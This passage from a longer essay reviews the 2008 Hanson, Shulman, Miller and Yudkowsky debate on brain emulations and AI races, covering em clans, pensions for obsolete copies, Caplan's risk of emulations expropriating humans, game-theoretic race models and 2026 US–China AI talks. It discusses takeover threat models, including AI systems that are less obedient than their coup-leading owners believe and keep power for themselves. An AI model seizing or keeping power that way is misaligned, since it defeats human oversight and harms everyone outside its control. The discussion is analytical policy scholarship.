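Hanson's later forecast in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) contained much of what Shulman had described. He expected short-lived copies to do most of the work. In his scenario, they start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close, which cuts the usual cost to a half or a third. Their makers think of the ending as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. All copies of one person form a clan, and its members trust one another more than identical twins do now, which is hard to reconcile with his 2008 remark. Strong central rulers also become more feasible. But about a thousand clans earn most of the wages, and strict rules limit favouritism within clans, so he still did not expect one group to take over.

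The reviewer of the book for the magazine Reason ("Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World") thought that ending copies would be a huge source of conflict, but that a copy with only enough computing time for its task would have little scope to rebel. The Alices have more scope because they run long enough to see their skills go out of date.

Obsolete copies would have less reason to resist being switched off if they could retire to a slower speed instead. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* at Slate Star Codex, gave an example in which a year of hardware at full speed costs $100. Running an emulation at a thousandth of that speed would cost 10 cents a year, which $10 in a bond paying 1% would cover indefinitely. That $10 pension adds 1% to the cost of a copy that works for ten years, but more than doubles the cost of one that works for a month, so competing employers would have the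 most reason to cut the pensions of short-lived workers. The retiree would also experience only a week in twenty years, and a war in the fast world could be over in seconds of the retiree's time.

Hanson hoped that emulations would leave humans alone, as people today leave the retired alone, largely for the reason he had given in December 2008: an attack would endanger institutions that emulations need too. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, criticized this hope at Econlib (2016). Emulations live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, Caplan put the risk at about 40% a year. That figure assumes about a hundred generations a year. At a thousand times human speed, with generations of 25 years, there would be 40 in a year and the risk would be 18%, or 33% over the two years that Hanson thought the era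 might last. Both calculations assume that the risk in each generation is independent of what happened in earlier ones. If the risk depends mainly on whether the first institutions are sound, several early generations without expropriation would be good evidence that later ones would leave humans alone too. Hanson replied, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry".

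Caplan did not expect a revolt, because he thought owners would copy the most docile people. He came close to Shulman's dilemma in a shorter post at Econlib (2016), when he argued that humans stay in charge if the machines' psychology is robot-like and are in danger if it is human-like. He did not consider what one owner might do with a docile population. Hanson thought extreme docility unlikely, because emulations are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not motivated by threats of pain. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would be those who expected decent treatment as emulations, unless somebody killed them against their will.

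### Digital minds and AI-enabled coups

In 2008 Shulman asked whether emulations could take the owners' wealth, and he later considered whether digital minds might have a right to some of it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) discusses minds with stronger moral claims to resources and influence than any human has. According to the *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, anyone who denies that humans matter more simply for being human may have to accept a duty to give such minds a great deal, possibly with very bad results for humans. The summary also describes a compromise based on how much more such a world would produce. If output grew a thousandfold, humans could give up 99% of it and still have ten times what they started with. This settlement would give the Alices less to fight for, but somebody would still have to guarantee it to the weaker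 side.

By 2025 the worry about obedient copies had shifted from emulations to trained AI models, and was discussed as the risk of AI-enabled coups. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. A small group with AI systems loyal only to that group would need far fewer people, though it would still need a lead over other groups, control of the systems and enough hardware to run them.

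Such a coup could also combine the two dangers that Shulman presented as alternatives. Its leaders would have to trust AI systems with the means to seize power, and could not easily have people supervise those systems, because most people would oppose the plan. AI systems that were less obedient than the leaders believed could then keep the power for themselves.

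## Miller's post: a costly first emulation and a race between governments

Shulman's argument applies once emulations cost less than the people they replace. James Miller's "Billion Dollar Bots" (2008) is about the years before that, when an emulation exists but is too expensive to put to work.

### From $3 million an hour to $100

Miller pointed out that better hardware makes up for worse software, so a group with crude emulation software can still succeed if it runs on enough machines. The group can rent them from cloud computing firms, which can quickly move machines between tasks and rent them out at off-peak times. Miller roughly estimated that $300 million would rent about $3 billion worth of hardware for 1,000 hours. He expected firms and rich individuals to pay this even at a large loss, because whoever made the first emulation would be sure of a place in the history books.

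Miller supposed that this emulation might need ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. The 1,000 hours would then produce 100 hours of thought, or two and a half working weeks, at $3 million an hour. To compete with a professional who earns $100 an hour, the cost would have to fall 30,000-fold, or halve about 15 times. If computing costs halve every 18 months, that would take about 22 years. If engineers also make the software a thousand times more efficient, in line with the several factors of ten that Hanson expected, the wait for hardware falls to about 7 years. If computing costs halve only every two and a half years, the wait is about 37 years without the software gains and 12 years with them.

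Miller thought that everyone would foresee this fall in cost and that the expectation alone would "radically change the world". His one example was that governments would race to develop cheap emulations, spending trillions on projects like the Manhattan Project.

This gap would be shorter if brain models arrived late. Suppose they arrive 15 years after $300 million of rented hardware would have been enough. Computing costs have then halved ten times, so the first emulation costs about $3,000 an hour, and making the software a thousand times more efficient lowers that to $3. The wait lasts only as long as engineers need to optimize the software. This now looks more likely than Miller's version because brain modelling is still far from human scale.

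A long gap would also affect the argument in Shulman's first post. At $3 million an hour, nobody would use emulations as researchers, so humans would do all the work of making them cheaper. By the time the software feedback loop could start, well-funded human teams in several countries might have already made the easy savings. But governments that had been preparing for years could put far more hardware into the loop once it started.

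Miller thought the gap might reconcile the two main debaters. In a comment on 30 November, he suggested that Hanson was describing the period after the first emulations, when no group would dominate, and Yudkowsky the period around an intelligence explosion, when one group would dominate or total war would be likely. If many years separate the two periods, both men could be right. But "Billion Dollar Bots" argues for a gap between the first emulation and cheap ones. Hanson's economy needs emulations that are already cheap, and by Shulman's argument the explosion could start as soon as emulations are cheap. Hanson also doubted Yudkowsky's account of the later period. In "Stuck In Throat", posted the same day, he wrote that he found it hardest to believe that an AI would go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week. But he also asked whether fast emulations might find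 it easier to track and manage such an AI, which would be one benefit of a long gap.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Miller feared that the American and Chinese militaries would face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone slow down to make sure that emulations were "friendly", meaning safe for humanity, but each would be better off taking huge risks to win, whatever the other did.

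Miller gave no payoffs, but invented ones show how the race works. In this example, winning is worth 10, losing 2 and a catastrophe 0. If both countries slow down, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 6 on average. If either or both race, there is a fixed risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone always wins, and two that race have even odds.

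| Choices | US, China at 20% risk | US, China at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| US races, China slows down | 8, 1.6 | 5, 1 |
| US slows down, China races | 1.6, 8 | 1, 5 |
| Both race | 4.8, 4.8 | 3, 3 |

At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the US does better by racing whatever China does. It scores 8 rather than 6 if China slows down, and 4.8 rather than 1.6 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and score 4.8, although each would score 6 if both slowed down. At a 50% risk, a country that races while its rival slows down scores only 5, so it would do better to slow down too and score 6. Each country then slows down if it trusts the other to do the same, and races if it doesn't. Racing against a slow rival stops being the better choice when the risk reaches 40%, or 13% if a catastrophe scores minus 20.

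Game theorists call this second situation a trust dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. People who want to race assume that the winner's AI could overpower a nuclear-armed state. If they are right, rivals have a reason to attack before the AI is finished, and the country that built it would be in danger if it lost control of it. A country doesn't need to be certain that its rival will slow down before doing so itself. At the 50% risk in the table, it should slow down if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, where mutual restraint scores 10 and racing alone scores 2, 11% confidence is enough.

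They also describe how a government without that trust might reason. It will build an AI if it sees a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build one. Miller's prisoner's dilemma is more plausible for emulations than for designed AI, because a government that has scanned people it trusts will probably think the risk of catastrophe is small.

### Would a leading power attack?

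Miller's race scenario depends on the assumption that losing would be very bad, which Shulman and Hanson were already arguing about in the comments under *Emulations Go Foom*. Hanson claimed that self-interest would restrain the powerful. Shulman replied that the powerful usually have selfish reasons to spare outsiders because they can trade with them or tax them. Those reasons disappear when people's labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive.

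Hanson took Shulman to mean that a leading power would obviously gain by killing everyone else, and he put that claim among the "crazy paranoid rants". Shulman said Hanson had misread him. He thought altruistic reasons for restraint would remain, and he expected most leading powers to plan at first only to disarm others and consolidate their own position, killing only as needed to stop rivals from developing similar capabilities.

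Miller defended the harsher claim with an example. Ten people are on an island with only enough food to keep one person alive for 100 months. Equal shares would last each of them 10 months, but someone who killed the rest would have food for all 100. Someone who cared only about expected months of life would gain by attacking if the chance of success were above 10%. The example depends on the food supply being fixed. If the ten could together grow more than they ate, killing the others would leave the killer worse off, and Hanson expected an emulation economy to grow very fast. Miller doubted that growth would remove the motive to attack, because usable energy in the universe is limited too and people who could live forever would care about how it is divided.

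Hanson answered with a parody of a speech about an enemy bent on annihilation, and said that war was rare and becoming rarer. Miller replied that war is rare because it isn't beneficial, and he put the share of men who die in warfare among the Yanomamö of Brazil at more than a third. Hanson agreed that war can be beneficial but wanted reasons to think it would be in this scenario. He saw emulation as a technology that displaces competitors by lowering costs, unlike nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war.

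Shulman's position was more moderate than the parody or the island. He wrote that an unstable arms race for a winner-take-all technology leaves two options, "treaties backed by inspection" or trust in the leading developer's motives. He said he preferred treaties.

When Hanson objected in the comments on "Billion Dollar Bots" that there need not be a race to win, Miller told him to ask what John von Neumann would do. Von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory, had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union. His example shows that a brilliant strategist can favor striking first, but the US government did not do so, even though it was the only nuclear power until 1949.

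### Total war as a self-fulfilling belief

Hanson replied more fully to Shulman, Miller and Yudkowsky in "Total Tech Wars", posted on 29 November. He argued that any conflict can look like a total war to people who believe the other side will accept nothing less than total victory. They will then put everything into winning, tolerate little dissent at home and refuse to cooperate. Their opponents have to respond in kind, so a total war exists whenever a substantial group believes in it. It need not involve fighting, since the best strategy may be to grow quietly and convert resources into weapons only at the end.

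Hanson accepted that brain emulation was the largest technological disruption he could foresee, and that a winner who believed in total war might seek an overwhelming military advantage. But he thought anyone who expected this had to explain why emulation differs from other big technologies. He wrote that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races they thought they had to win, and that they overestimate the advantage of moving first. He also warned that careless talk about total war could help cause one.

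The payoff table shows a trust dilemma when the risk of catastrophe is 50%. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side believes about the other. In Miller's prisoner's dilemma, these beliefs make no difference, because racing is the better choice even against a rival who is certain to slow down.

In the comments, Yudkowsky similarly distinguished three kinds of technological landscape. On a smooth one, nobody can take everything, even if nobody shares technology. On a steep one, a project that keeps its discoveries to itself pulls ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. On one with cliffs, a single further discovery gives somebody the option of taking over the world, even if everyone has shared until then. Expectations can be self-fulfilling only on the steep landscape. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably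 steep and AI probably had cliffs. Hanson replied that calling a technology far more winner-take-all than any before it required "a damn good additional argument", which he had not yet seen.

The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky distinguished being able to dominate the world from doing so. He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to leave one local group able to become a singleton. Whether that group kills, starves or rules anybody depends on what it wants, and binding agreements with continuous monitoring might prevent the situation from arising. He found a future without any singleton "obviously abhorrent" because its inhabitants would waste much of the universe's resources on defence and on a race to seize more, and nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds. If no project could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would want emulations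 to set up a constitution, enforced by the computers they run on and controlled by majority vote.

Hanson agreed that a singleton might be desirable if people could choose the right sort, but he was wary of the war that might be needed to create it. He said that announcing a plan for one's AI to take over the world sounded like declaring total war. Yudkowsky protested that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson's best point was that even a project that is wrong to think it can take over could start a serious conflict by saying so. This applies equally to Miller's governments, which would be acting on expectations about emulations still years from being useful.

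### Preventive attacks and cutting corners

In his book *Singularity rising*, Miller (2012) covered self-improving AI and genetic enhancement as well as emulation. He also extended the von Neumann remark, arguing that a nuclear power might risk a world war by attacking an enemy to stop it from finishing a world-conquering AI, even if it was wrong to believe the AI was nearly finished. Miller's list of publications includes a later chapter on how AI's expected performance will shape present behaviour.

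*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a preventive attack is likely. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not destroy a rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the danger would grow if one side saw the other's AI already improving itself rapidly. Miller's gap would give governments years of warning in which to negotiate or prepare an attack.

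Shulman worked on the other danger, that racers neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

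Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and each such gain is worth *s·e*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, *ε/n*. The two balance when

s = μ / (e·n)

or at full precaution if that figure exceeds 1. Knowledge of capabilities changes the result. When *μ* is 2, so that skill matters twice as much as precaution, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

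| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader takes as much care as it can while staying ahead of the second team. At full enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a precaution level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster, while one who is 1 ahead can be completely safe. This supports a hope Miller raised in his post, that the US would be so far ahead that China would not try to win and the US could go slowly. Miller doubted this would happen because China's economy was growing so fast.

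Shulman's support for inspections is compatible with the model's finding that information makes this race more dangerous. The information in the model is about who is ahead, while treaty inspectors would check whether each side was keeping to agreed limits. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found that a large lead may not be enough to stop a race. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which can be much worse than losing. The temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level. With a wider gap, the leader may pause while the country behind keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. Both pause only when they think a catastrophe would be bad enough.

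### What governments had done by late 2026

Miller correctly predicted that expectations about the technology would lead to enormous spending before it could pay for itself, and he correctly predicted which two countries would be the main rivals. But he expected governments to pay, and the money for AI has come mainly from companies and their investors. Even the Chinese roadmap to superintelligence that Roussel and colleagues cite as an argument against an American pause, which includes more than $53 billion of investment, came from the head of Alibaba. Trained AI models also don't have the long gap that Miller described, since they are expensive to train but comparatively cheap to run.

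Some Americans have called for the government project Miller predicted. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. Katzke and Futerman judged at the end of that year that the idea had not yet had much influence on policy. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that only a healthy American lead would leave a margin for safety, which is close to what Miller hoped. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not attack first.

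White House insiders quoted in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* considered losing the lead to China a bigger danger than the technology itself. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said that China would win if the US hobbled itself with unnecessary regulation. Governments in Miller's prisoner's dilemma reason the same way. Yet the US has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which is hard to reconcile with a total tech war. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if Americans keep describing a race, a danger Hanson described in 2008.

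The two governments have begun to talk. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs at the White House on 24 September 2026. They still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump rejected global regulation while Xi again called for cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

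These talks might build some of the trust that mutual restraint needs, but they fall well short of the treaties with inspections that Shulman wanted. Experts disagree about whether such treaties are feasible. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide, so a treaty could cover such projects even if it could not cover AI in general. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to human-level AI, and proposes new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Inspectors would have particular trouble finding the project in "Billion Dollar Bots", which rents ordinary machines at off-peak hours and has no data centre of its own.
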